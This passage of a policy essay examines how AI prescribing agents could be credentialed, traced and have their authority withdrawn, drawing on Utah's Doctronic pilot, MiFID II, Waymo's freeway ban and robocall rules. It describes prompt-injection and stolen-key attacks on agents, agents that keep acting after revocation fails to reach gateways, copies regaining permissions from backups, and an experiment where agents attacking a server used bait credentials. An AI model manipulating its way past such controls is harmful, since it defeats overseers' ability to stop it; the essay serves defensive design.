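Doctronic's 12-month term ended around 24 October 2026. The agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months. Doctronic had to request it at least 30 days before the term ended, and the office had to decide before the term expired. The state's FAQ says current law allows up to two extensions. It still lists Doctronic among the refill pilots, but describes any continuation past October as the office's decision.

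As of early December, no one had publicly reported that the pilot had been extended or had ended, so it isn't clear whether the agreement is still in force. There is also no public sign that the agent has started sending renewals without a doctor's prior approval. In its report on the five-month results, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as being in phase one.

If the agreement has lapsed, Doctronic could probably still offer something like phase one, because a doctor who reads the file and decides on each renewal is practising ordinary telemedicine. But it could not let the agent renew prescriptions on its own, and section 15(D) would no longer protect the doctors whose names it used.

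### What an investigator could find

Keeping controlled drugs out of the pilots is sensible, since nobody knows yet how easily a determined patient could fool the agent. But it leaves Utah testing AI on the prescriptions that are hardest to trace. Jessup's lisinopril prescription needs no DEA number, doesn't appear in the state's monitoring database, and isn't subject to the DEA's rules for signing electronic prescriptions.

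Suppose an investigator has a complaint about Jessup's renewal and wants to know who decided on it:

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Pharmacy | Dr Harker's name and NPI, the drug and the dose |
| Notice that AI produced the renewal | Pharmacy, if it keeps the notice | That software was involved |
| Insurance claim | Insurer, if she used insurance | That she collected the tablets |
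| Decision log | Doctronic | Her answers and how the agent reached its decision |
| Monthly report | State | Totals and a few anonymous excerpts |

An investigator can quickly trace the prescription to Dr Harker. In phase one he can explain why he approved the renewal, but in phase three he may never have heard of Jessup, and can only refer the investigator to Doctronic. The explanation is then in the decision log, which belongs to the company under investigation.

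Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review. But the agreement doesn't set a minimum time for keeping it, and Doctronic also promises to store no more patient data than care and quality checks require. That limit protects Jessup's privacy, but an investigator who arrives two years later may find nothing. The agreement also excuses the agent from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient, so Dr Harker might have no chart to show the investigator.

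The doctor's NPI is also a poor way to find other renewals by the same agent. Doctronic could put every renewal under one doctor's number, where they would mix with that doctor's own prescriptions, or spread them across a hundred doctors so that no single total looked unusual. Pharmacists should see that a renewal came from AI, but the agreement doesn't require the notice to name the product or its version. If an update in March made the agent miss a dangerous drug interaction, pharmacies couldn't identify the affected patients from their own records and would have to rely on Doctronic for the list.

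## Choosing what an AI credential attaches to

Dr Lindqvist is one person, so it is clear what her licence attaches to. An AI agent that renews prescriptions could run as a thousand copies at once and use a different model the next day. If a state wanted prescriptions to carry the agent's own credential, it would first have to decide what that credential attaches to.

Suppose an invented company, Tarn Health, runs a renewal agent. The agent is built on Osprey, a general-purpose AI model that another company developed and that dozens of other medical services also use. Tarn adds its own instructions, drug list and safety checks. A regulator could attach the credential to any of five things:

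| Unit | In this example | What a suspension would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Osprey, in every release | Prescribing by Tarn and by every other service that uses Osprey |
| Model version | Osprey 4.1 | Prescribing by every service on that release, until it switches to another |
| Running instance | The copy handling Carol Jessup's request | One patient's renewal |
| Deployed service | Tarn's renewal agent, with its model, instructions, drug list and checks | All of Tarn's renewals, whichever model it uses |
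| Company | Tarn Health | Tarn's renewals and any other regulated acts its agents perform |

The model is the easiest option to rule out. If the fault lay in Tarn's drug list, suspending Osprey would disrupt dozens of services that had not caused the problem, and Tarn could move the list to a rival model the same day. If the developer had published Osprey for anyone to download, it also couldn't recall the copies.

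### An overnight update

Suppose the developer replaces Osprey 4.1 with 4.2, and Tarn's agent then stops asking patients about dizziness. A credential attached to the model, the service or the company would still be valid, although nobody had tested the agent with 4.2. A credential attached to version 4.1 would stop working, so pharmacies would refuse Tarn's renewals until somebody approved 4.2. That is safer, but patients would run out of tablets even when an update was harmless, and Tarn would have a reason to delay security fixes.

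The model's version number also doesn't reflect changes that Tarn makes itself. Tarn could drop half its safety questions without changing Osprey. A useful version number would cover the whole service, including the instructions, the drug list and the checks.

Updates don't always reach every copy. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had old code, which sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A register that listed only the firm's newest version would have been wrong about the eighth server. The record of each act therefore needs to identify the version that produced it.

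European financial markets already have something close to this. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since 2018, investment firms report their trades to national regulators. Each report identifies the algorithm that made the investment decision, if one did, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade. The firm creates the algorithms' identifiers itself, but each must be unique to one program or trading strategy, and the firm may never reuse it. A hospital that gave Dr Osei's old code to her replacement would break this rule. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm sent each order, and to cancel all its outstanding orders at once in an emergency.

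The regulator authorises the firm, so the algorithm's identifier grants no authority. But the identifier lets the regulator ask about one algorithm's trades, and the firm can switch that algorithm off while the others keep running.

The main weakness is that each firm makes up its own identifiers. Two firms that bought the same faulty algorithm could report it under unrelated names, so a regulator would have trouble seeing that they shared a fault. Firms also have some discretion over when an edited algorithm counts as a new one. A register for prescribing agents could avoid the first problem by requiring each service to list the model it runs on, so that a regulator who found a fault in Osprey 4.2 could look up every service using it.

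The second problem is harder because no regulator could examine every edit to every agent. Somebody has to separate large changes from small ones, and Tarn would have a reason to call all of its changes small. It would help to define a large change by what Tarn altered, such as the model, the drug list or the safety questions, rather than by Tarn's opinion of the effect. After a large change, the agent could go back to the kind of review that Utah's pilots use in phase one.

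### A thousand copies

At lunchtime Tarn's agent deals with 1,000 patients at once, using a separate instance for each. If each conversation takes three minutes, Tarn runs 20,000 instances an hour, and each ends before a regulator could read its entry in a register. Suspending only the instance that wrongly renewed Jessup's tablets would achieve nothing, because the others have the same fault, so a suspension has to apply to all the copies.

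*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that copies of the same agent can still behave differently. One user may give unusual instructions, or an attacker may take over a single conversation. Suppose a patient pastes in text that causes one of 1,000 copies to renew a drug he shouldn't have, while the other 999 work properly. Closing the whole service would be excessive, but an investigator would need a way to find that conversation, so each instance needs an identifier, though not a licence.

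California treats all the copies of a driverless car's software as one driver, and the manufacturer holds the permits. A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to carry the public, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For ordinary cars, each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that had received a permit to test without one.

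The DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, used these permits to restrict Waymo in November 2026. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the company's driverless taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports the DMV's finding that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service.

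Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which is good evidence that the credential should attach to the fleet rather than to each car. Taking only those three off the road would have left hundreds of others running the same software.

The DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If it had restricted only the deployment permit, Waymo might have been able to send the same cars back onto the freeway as a test. The restriction covered only freeways, so Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets. The state went further with Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023, when it suspended the company's permit to operate without a driver, as The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits* describes.

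A regulator can therefore give the credential to a large unit and still suspend only part of what that unit does. The DMV's April rules let it limit how many cars a manufacturer runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. A medical regulator could stop Tarn from renewing blood thinners while letting it continue to renew cholesterol tablets, or cap its daily renewals. Regulators would also be less reluctant to act, because fewer patients would lose their treatment.

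California acted six days after the cars entered the closure, while the DEA took nearly seventeen months to suspend Dawn Evert. California had a somewhat easier case, because anybody can see a taxi in a closed lane, but a bad renewal may look fine until the patient has a stroke. An agent's regulator would need better records to act as quickly as California did.

The DMV's new rules require some of the right records. Police can now send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Manufacturers also have to report system failures, hard braking and the number of miles their vehicles drive. The mileage matters because a high count of incidents may only reflect a lot of driving, just as a high count for Dr Lindqvist may only reflect a long patient list.

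A state's suspension applies only within that state. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Waymo has a valuable reputation to protect, but a small company selling $4 renewals might keep selling them in Nevada after a California suspension.

### A task split between firms

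Suppose Jessup's personal AI assistant, made by one company, collects her medical records and sends them to Tarn. Tarn's agent decides to renew her prescription, and a third company's agent checks for dangerous drug combinations. The assistant leaves out a kidney test result, the checker misses an interaction, and Jessup ends up in hospital.

Suspending Tarn would stop its renewals, but the checker would still miss interactions for other services. If the checker were suspended instead, Tarn could switch to another one and keep using whatever records patients' assistants sent. A credential for the model would be worse, because the assistant and Tarn's agent might both use Osprey and have made different mistakes. Instance numbers would help an investigator only if the three companies had linked their records.

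Even the number of agents can be unclear. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent broadly enough to include both a single copy and a system of several agents acting together. By that definition, Jessup's renewal could be the work of three agents or of one.

A sensible rule would make one credential holder, here Tarn, responsible for the finished prescription, as Dr Lindqvist is responsible for one that her receptionist typed. Under a similar rule in MiFID II, when several algorithms help to carry out a trade, the firm must decide which one has primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. But that rule works inside a single firm, and Tarn can't switch off another company's agent.

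A phone call may pass through several companies before anyone answers, so under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where the call starts attaches a digital signature showing how much it knows about the caller. At the highest level, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has a right to use the number. At the lowest level, the company shows only where the call entered its network. The signature identifies the company that vouched for the call, so an investigator who wants the caller's name has to ask that company.

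Each phone company must also file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up in 2021. The filing identifies the company and describes how it prevents illegal calls. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the database has over 11,000 filings, and a company may accept calls directly only from listed companies. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) describes a company that loses its listing as "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network".

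Most of the removals so far concern paperwork. Companies had to update their filings by 26 February 2024. Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* recounts that the FCC told 2,411 of them to correct their filings in December 2024. In August 2025, about eighteen months after the deadline, it removed 185 companies. Other companies had two business days to stop accepting calls directly from those 185, according to tlp.law's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). Less than three weeks after the first removal, the FCC removed another 1,203.

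On 2 September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed fourteen more. It had ordered them to correct their filings and show cause why they should stay, but they had either not responded or not made meaningful changes. A company can also lose its listing for misconduct. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes a company that had certified, under penalty of perjury, that it would help the FCC investigate illegal robocalls. The company then failed to cooperate, and the FCC removed it because the certification was untrue.

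Removing a company works even if it doesn't cooperate with the FCC, because thousands of other companies have to refuse its calls. A prescribing scheme could copy this by allowing pharmacies to accept AI prescriptions only from listed services, and Tarn to accept interaction checks only from listed checkers. If a regulator then removed Tarn's checker from the list, Tarn and every other service that relied on it would have to stop using it.

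The scheme has two drawbacks that matter for prescribing. First, removing a phone company disconnects all its customers, including honest ones, much as suspending Tarn would affect patients with legitimate renewals. Second, the people behind a removed company can come back under another name. Concerned about this, the FCC has proposed collecting the names and stakes of everyone who owns 10% or more of a phone company. It also wants information on related companies and on any investigations of the owners and managers in the past five years.

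### What the proposals would register

Several groups have proposed registers or identifiers designed for AI. They choose different units, mostly because they are trying to solve different problems.

Chan and colleagues propose an identifier so that people know which AI system they are dealing with and investigators know whom to ask when something goes wrong. It has one part for the system, which changes if the underlying model changes, and one for the instance, which is roughly a single chat session. The identifier can link to a document describing the system and to a list of past incidents. It can also link an instance to the instances that created it or that it created.

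Those links are meant for cases like Jessup's. In one of the paper's examples, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent creates helpers, perhaps on other companies' systems. The phone company records each helper's identifier with the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and then to the user. According to the paper, investigators might be able to identify the user without the links by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

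The biggest difficulty is that the company running the AI issues the identifier, and somebody who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has no such company. Chan and colleagues leave that case for later work. Even on a company's system, a user can break the link to the earlier identifier by copying an old conversation into a new one. These gaps matter less for prescribing, because a pharmacy could refuse any prescription without an identifier. But an instance is still too small to suspend, so the proposal helps much more with tracing than with punishment.

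Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August workshop that places more emphasis on privacy. An agent, or in practice its operator, registers with an independent registry and names the person or company responsible. The agent then gets a pseudonymous identifier that works like a number plate. A stranger who sees it learns little, but can ask the registry to trace the owner. The registry can also hold a profile that lists the models the agent uses, the tests it has passed, what it may do and who authorised it. Because agents can split, merge and copy themselves, the registry would also need to track their ancestry.

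The argument for pseudonyms is that a central record of everything people's agents do would be dangerous, and that most transactions don't justify one. Checking would be optional, with more information available for riskier acts, and the scheme could start without a new law.

Those choices are wrong for prescribing. The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. If Tarn's agent sent renewals to fifty pharmacies under fifty identifiers, nobody could add up its prescriptions without the registry's help. The check must also be mandatory for pharmacists. Patients' privacy deserves protection, but prescribers' names have never been secret. The profile is the part worth borrowing, because a regulator could use it to see which services used Osprey 4.2.

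Arbel and colleagues think that tracing an act to a human, which they call "thin" identity, solves only half the problem. The other half is "thick" identity, which means picking out the AI agent itself as something with stable goals that a penalty could influence. They explain the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets her way, the law has to punish both. Regulators don't know which of these cases applies to a thousand copies of an agent.

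The paper proposes to avoid counting agents by having each group work inside an "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AI systems run. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credential would be the A-corp's act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue copy. The agents in charge would have a reason to lend the credential only to agents that shared their goals, because a mistake could lose them the money and computing power they need. The registry could also publish limits, such as the kinds of transaction each agent may carry out. The paper predicts that the law will eventually have to require A-corps, perhaps starting with areas such as health care and finance.

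Attaching the credential to an A-corp works well when an agent runs as a thousand copies and fairly well when a task is split among agents, but badly when an agent is updated overnight. An A-corp stays the same legal entity even if every agent inside it changes. That is useful for collecting a debt, but a licence to prescribe is a judgement about competence, which can change when the agents do. The DEA already faces a similar problem with pharmacies that change owners.

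Hadfield and colleagues raise the most serious objection, that people could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. They also doubt that accountability requires legal personhood for AI systems. The A-corp paper predicts that registration and funding costs will discourage owners from setting up one company after another. But the FCC's trouble with returning phone companies suggests that filing a form and paying a fee won't stop people who profit from breaking the rules. Even so, by late August Argentina's Congress was considering a bill for such entities, and Delaware had introduced a similar proposal.

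The EU's AI Act attaches registration to the system, through a public register of certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Before selling one, its provider must enter the provider's own details and the system's name, purpose and status, including whether it is still on the market. Public bodies that use such a system must register too. Entries for police, migration and border systems go in a section the public can't see. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months.

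A public list lets regulators, journalists and the people affected find out that a system exists and who is behind it. But it records products rather than individual acts, so it couldn't show who had renewed Jessup's tablets. A prescribing agent might not be on the list at all, because software that makes treatment decisions would probably count as a medical device, which the EU also treats as high-risk but records in a separate database.

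The designers of these schemes have to decide how much to require of an agent that books restaurants and how much of one that prescribes drugs. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed tiers of registration. Chan and colleagues and Hadfield and colleagues would likewise require more of agents that can do more damage, for example by moving large sums of money. Tiers keep a register small enough for somebody to check, but an agent can drift from one tier to another. Jessup's assistant only fetched records, so it might have needed no registration, yet its omission helped put her in hospital. It is easier to decide where registration should be required for regulated acts, because the law already lists the acts that need a licence. The law could hold whoever performs one responsible for any help they get from unregistered agents.

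### One number with several parts

No single unit passes all three tests, but a prescription can carry more than one. Dr Osei's prescriptions already do this with a hospital number and a suffix. A prescription from Tarn's agent could carry three parts:

| Part | What it leads to | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Service number | Tarn's entry in the register, including its owners | Checking the authority, counting prescriptions and suspending the agent |
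| Version number | The exact model, instructions, drug list and checks | Finding every patient whom a bad update affected |
| Instance number | The record of one patient's conversation | Working out what happened to that patient |

Only the service number would carry authority. Tarn, the company, would hold it because software can't answer a regulator's letter. A suspension could cover the whole service, one version or one group of drugs. Pharmacies could use the version number to find for themselves which patients a bad update affected, which they can't do in the Doctronic pilot.

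Tarn could also get around a service number by registering ten nearly identical services and moving its patients to the second when it lost the first. The register should therefore list the people who own and control each service, as the FCC wants to do for phone companies, and a regulator should be able to suspend all of their services together. The owners could still register under a relative's name, and the best way to catch them would be for an analyst to notice that a service had 40,000 patients in its first week.

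## Binding an agent's acts to its credential and withdrawing it

A three-part number on Carol Jessup's prescription would identify Tarn's service, its version and the instance that dealt with her, but a forger could copy it as easily as a DEA number. The pharmacist needs evidence that Tarn's agent sent the prescription, and the regulator needs a way to make pharmacies refuse Tarn's prescriptions.

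*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides identity binding into two steps. The first authenticates a person or company, and the second links that identity to an agent or to one of its acts.

### One renewal, from the regulator to the log

The scheme below relies on digital signatures made with a secret key and checked with a public one, like those on electronic prescriptions. A renewal could go like this:

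1. The regulator checks who owns Tarn and tests its agent. It then signs a statement that Tarn may renew certain drugs under its service number and that Tarn uses a particular public key. A signed statement that the holder can show to anyone, and that anyone can check without phoning the issuer, is a verifiable credential.
2. Jessup proves her identity and asks for a renewal. Tarn starts an instance of its agent, which creates its own pair of keys.
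3. Tarn's server signs an access token for that instance. An access token is a short piece of data that a program sends with a request to show what it may do. This one permits one renewal of lisinopril for Jessup, for up to 90 tablets, at one pharmacy in Moab, within ten minutes. It also contains the instance's public key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.
4. The agent questions Jessup, decides to renew, and signs the prescription with the instance's secret key. It sends the prescription, the token and Tarn's credential to the pharmacy.
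5. The pharmacy's software checks all three signatures. It also checks that the prescription is within the token's limits, that the token is unexpired and unused, and that the regulator hasn't withdrawn Tarn's credential.
6. The pharmacy and Tarn each log who authorised the renewal, which instance carried it out and what happened.

These checks take almost no time. In ten runs of a similar scheme with a real language model, creating, passing on and checking the tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds (Prakash, 2026, *AIP*).

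Most agents today have much weaker credentials. Many use a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls bearer tokens "the worst kind" of credential because they are easy to copy and often permit far too much. Prakash cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers offering tools to AI agents.

Agents also often act through a person's own account. The log then shows the same entry whether the person or the agent acted, as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The paper recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent that used it.

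An agent may also need to pass on part of its authority. Suppose Tarn's agent asks another company's agent to check Jessup's medicines for dangerous combinations. The checker needs permission to read her medicine list but not to prescribe. Tarn's agent can ask Tarn's server for a narrower token, or it can add a signed restriction to its own token and pass that on without contacting the server. If the checker then passes the job to a third agent, the signed links form a delegation chain that leads back to Tarn.

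Each link should permit no more than the link before it. Prakash's design rejects any token that adds a permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to time, so a helper's permission can't outlast the permission of the agent that granted it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If every signature is valid, the pharmacist knows that nobody has altered the prescription and that whoever signed it had the instance's key. She doesn't know why the agent chose the drug, or whether a thief had the key.

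| What went wrong | Does the prescription pass the checks? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the dose in transit | No | The pharmacy's check |
| The agent prescribed a drug its token didn't cover | No | The pharmacy's check |
| A thief used Tarn's keys | Yes | Prescriptions missing from Tarn's log |
| A patient's message manipulated the agent | Yes | The record of the conversation |
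| The agent misjudged the case | Yes | A doctor's review |
| Tarn falsified its log | Yes | The pharmacy's own records |

Prakash tested the AIP scheme with 100 attempts at each of six kinds of attack, including forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to use a tool that the token didn't cover. AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but didn't stop agents from passing on authority too many times or without giving a reason.

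That is a useful test of the software, but every attack broke a rule that AIP was designed to enforce, and none used a stolen key or a manipulated agent. Prakash acknowledges that the scheme doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has, or a thief from reusing a captured token until it expires. The record an agent signs when it finishes a job is also only its own account unless somebody else checks the result.

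*Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping keys in hardware that doesn't release them, as phones do with the passkeys that replace passwords. A thief then can't copy the key, but he may not need to if he can manipulate the agent into having the hardware sign whatever he wants. The paper therefore adds limits signed by a person and, for some acts, a person's approval each time. Approval works for an occasional large purchase, but at thousands of renewals an hour, the people approving them would soon stop reading the requests. South warns that frequent requests lead users to approve by reflex.

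The damage a thief can do depends on which key he steals. With one instance's key and token, he can send at most one renewal to one pharmacy. With the key that Tarn's server uses to sign tokens, he can create as many instances as he likes. With the regulator's key, he could invent companies. The regulator's and Tarn's keys therefore need hardware protection most, and Tarn's server should not sign tokens faster than Tarn's real patients arrive.

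### Why a withdrawn credential keeps working

If the regulator withdraws Tarn's credential at noon, the signature on it is still mathematically valid at one o'clock, so a pharmacy that checks only signatures will accept it. Checking signatures without contacting the regulator lets pharmacies work when the register is down, but they also need a way to learn about withdrawals.

Sending every pharmacy a message isn't enough by itself. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a test of this on sixteen rented servers. Eight were gateways, which allow or block an agent's requests. The researchers sent a withdrawal notice to two relays, each responsible for four gateways, then cut one relay's connection to its gateways. The relay still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender had good reason to think the withdrawal had worked. But the relay's four gateways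 allowed all 112 requests they received, out of 225 in the whole test, and every one took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of servers. Once the connection was restored, the gateways blocked every request.

The 50% failure rate doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers put half the gateways behind the broken relay. They also tested a live AI agent on ten tasks with files and databases. The gateways blocked all 31 of the agent's later requests when the withdrawal reached them, but when it didn't, the agent made 344 more requests and 145 changes. The test shows that a live agent will keep acting if the withdrawal doesn't reach the gateways. It doesn't show how much damage a better agent would do, because it used only one model, which completed just four of 60 runs successfully.

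The sender should therefore count a withdrawal as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and nobody has seen a later act succeed. A regulator could require the same confirmation from pharmacies and phone those that don't reply. The delay can also cost Tarn money. According to Blycha and colleagues, a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound at common law to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing its authority has ended.

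#### Authority that the agent has passed on

Suppose Tarn and a competitor, Birch Health, both use the same checking agent. When Tarn loses its credential, the checker should stop working for Tarn but continue for Birch. If the checker had passed some of Tarn's work to a fourth company, that company should lose its access too, even if Tarn has never heard of it.

In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) propose a rule for deciding which agents lose authority when a link is withdrawn. An agent keeps its authority if another valid chain still leads to it, and loses it if every chain runs through the withdrawn link. They replayed 500 recorded runs of 25 agent workflows. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had authority from elsewhere, and the rule kept it working in all of them. A simpler method, which cuts off everything below the withdrawn link, stopped the agent every time. Another simple method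 has each company withdraw only what it can see, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed company boundaries.

The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these counts don't show how common the problems are. The rule assumes that one valid authorisation is enough, which would be wrong for a scheme like Nolla's first phase, where two doctors must approve. The rule also doesn't address how quickly those who should lose authority find out.

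If Tarn and Birch lose their credentials on the same day, the software has to remove both links before working out which agents are still authorised. If it handles each withdrawal separately, each check will show that the other company still authorises the checker, and the software will leave it running. In simulated networks, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

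#### Work already under way

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. If Tarn's agent sent Jessup's renewal on Friday and the pharmacy plans to fill it on Monday, revoking the credential on Sunday may not prevent that.

Zhu and Wang (2026) ran a 17-case test in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In two cases, a controller cancelled a task and the agent's program acknowledged the order, but an act already scheduled still went through. In another, the act went through even though the authority for it had been withdrawn in the central ledger. The act failed only when the system receiving it had also been told to refuse the old authority, including after a restart. The test used no real outside services, so it checks the method's logic more than its reliability.

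For prescriptions, the remedy is fairly simple. The pharmacy should check the register when the prescription arrives and again when it hands over the tablets.

#### Copies and backups

Copying an agent can also copy its permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full permission, they can spend 200 between them. A copy that was offline when a permission was withdrawn may come back with that permission, and so may a copy restored from a backup.

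The paper proposes a ledger outside the agents' control. Each new copy of an agent gets a new identity and a share of the remaining allowance, and an agent restored from old software doesn't regain its old authority. The ledger made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, in two different setups. But this works only if every protected act has to go through the ledger. That is easier to ensure for prescribing, because an agent can't hand out tablets itself, and even thousands of copies would need a pharmacy to accept their prescriptions.

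### Comparing the remedies

A token can expire quickly, or pharmacies can look up withdrawn credentials in a status list that the issuer publishes. The issuer can also send out notices, or limit how many times a token works. These methods allow different numbers of acts after a withdrawal:

| Remedy | Most acts after withdrawal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Rate of acts × time until expiry | The issuer must keep replacing it |
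| Status list | Rate of acts × age of the pharmacy's copy | Pharmacies must keep downloading it |
| Withdrawal notice | Rate of acts × delivery time | A pharmacy that misses it carries on |
| Limit on uses | Number of uses left | Someone must keep a reliable count |

A rule like VERA's, which follows the delegation chain to determine whose authority ends, works with any of the remedies in the table. The choice of remedy determines how soon that authority ends.

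Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared similar methods in a simulation. An agent made 100 requests per unit of time and lost its authority at the start. It made 6,000 more requests with a token that lasted 60 units, 2,400 when it checked its status every 23 units, 500 when a withdrawal notice took five units to arrive, and 50 with a limit of 50 uses. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, concludes that agents making more than about ten requests a second shouldn't have credentials limited only by time.

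The limit on uses has an advantage because a faster agent runs out of uses sooner, but the size of the gap depends on the settings. An agent making 100 requests per unit of time exhausts its 50 uses in half a unit, so a token that expired after half a unit would have done equally well. The figure for status checks is also based on a network delay of one unit, while the figure for notices is based on a delay of five. With a delay of five for both, the formula gives 2,800 for status checks.

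In a second simulation with slower agents, the four methods allowed between 15 and 35 unauthorised requests on average, and withdrawal notices did best. In a third, the system itself detected odd behaviour and withdrew the authority, and frequent status checks did best. The simulations had at most ten agents. Parakhin notes that a limit on uses doesn't stop a hostile agent from choosing the 50 most harmful requests.

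Counting uses is harder when many parties accept the same token. If fifty pharmacies accept a 50-use token and each counts only its own uses, the agent could use it 2,500 times. Tarn's token avoids this because it works only once, at one named pharmacy, which can record the use itself.

Short-lived tokens have a different problem in Tarn's case, because Tarn's own server issues them. If Tarn itself is misbehaving, it will keep issuing tokens after the regulator acts, so the regulator needs to control the credential that those tokens depend on. The regulator could sign a new one-day credential for Tarn every morning, so that a withdrawal would take effect by the next morning even at a pharmacy that had missed every notice. If pharmacies also downloaded a status list every few minutes, they would learn of most withdrawals much sooner. They would need a rule for when the list is unavailable,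 such as relying on the last copy for up to four hours and then refusing AI prescriptions until the list is available again.

### How many harmful acts get through

All these remedies shorten the time between a decision to withdraw a credential and the moment pharmacies stop accepting it. But somebody must notice the problem and make the decision first, and the harmful acts continue meanwhile:

**harmful acts = rate of harmful acts × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)**

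A hypothetical doctor writes one unjustified opioid prescription a day. By comparison, Tarn's agent handles an average of 5,000 renewals an hour, and after a bad update, 2% of them are harmful, or 100 an hour.

| | Doctor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | 1 a day | 100 an hour |
| Time to detect the problem | 365 days | 72 hours |
| Time to decide to stop it | 150 days | 24 hours |
| Time until pharmacies refuse | 7 days | 1 hour |
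| Total delay | 522 days | 97 hours |
| Harmful acts | 522 | 9,700 |

The regulator stops the agent about 130 times faster than it stops the doctor, but the agent still issues nearly 19 times as many harmful prescriptions. Detection accounts for most of the delay in both cases, about 70% for the doctor and 74% for the agent. Instant withdrawal at every pharmacy would prevent only 100 of the agent's 9,700 harmful renewals, while noticing the problem after one day instead of three would prevent 4,800.

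A stolen key can reverse this. Suppose a thief takes the key with which Tarn signs its tokens and sends 100 false prescriptions a minute. Within a minute, Tarn's software detects that pharmacies are receiving prescriptions that aren't in its log, and the regulator's system suspends the credential a minute later. If pharmacies download the status list once an hour, the thief could send up to 6,200 prescriptions, 6,000 of them after the suspension but before pharmacies download the new list. If they download it every five minutes, the thief could send up to 700. Fast propagation is therefore worthwhile when detection and the decision to suspend are automatic, but it does little about a bad update that nobody notices until patients fall ill.

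Automatic detection can work quickly. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked a server that offered them a fake credential as bait. Three agents used it, and the server withdrew their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after offering it. The server then refused 58 more requests from them, while other agents kept their access. Those times mostly measure how long the agents took to use the bait, and three cases are too few to show much about typical speed.

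The same experiment produced a false alarm. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it came across the bait, used that instead and lost its access. If an automatic system cut off Tarn's access this way, thousands of patients might be unable to renew their tablets. An automatic alarm should therefore only pause a credential, and a person should decide within hours whether to restore it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* allows for this by giving each agent's credential four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired credential stays on file, so investigators can still trace what the agent did with it.

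Under the formula, reducing the rate also reduces the harm. If Tarn first gave a new version to one patient in 100, the same update would cause about one harmful renewal an hour, or 97 before the regulator stopped it. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because a problem that affects fewer patients takes longer to notice. Pharmacies can also use the version number to catch some harmful renewals after filling them, by holding back bags still on the shelf and phoning patients who have already collected theirs.

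### Which standards exist

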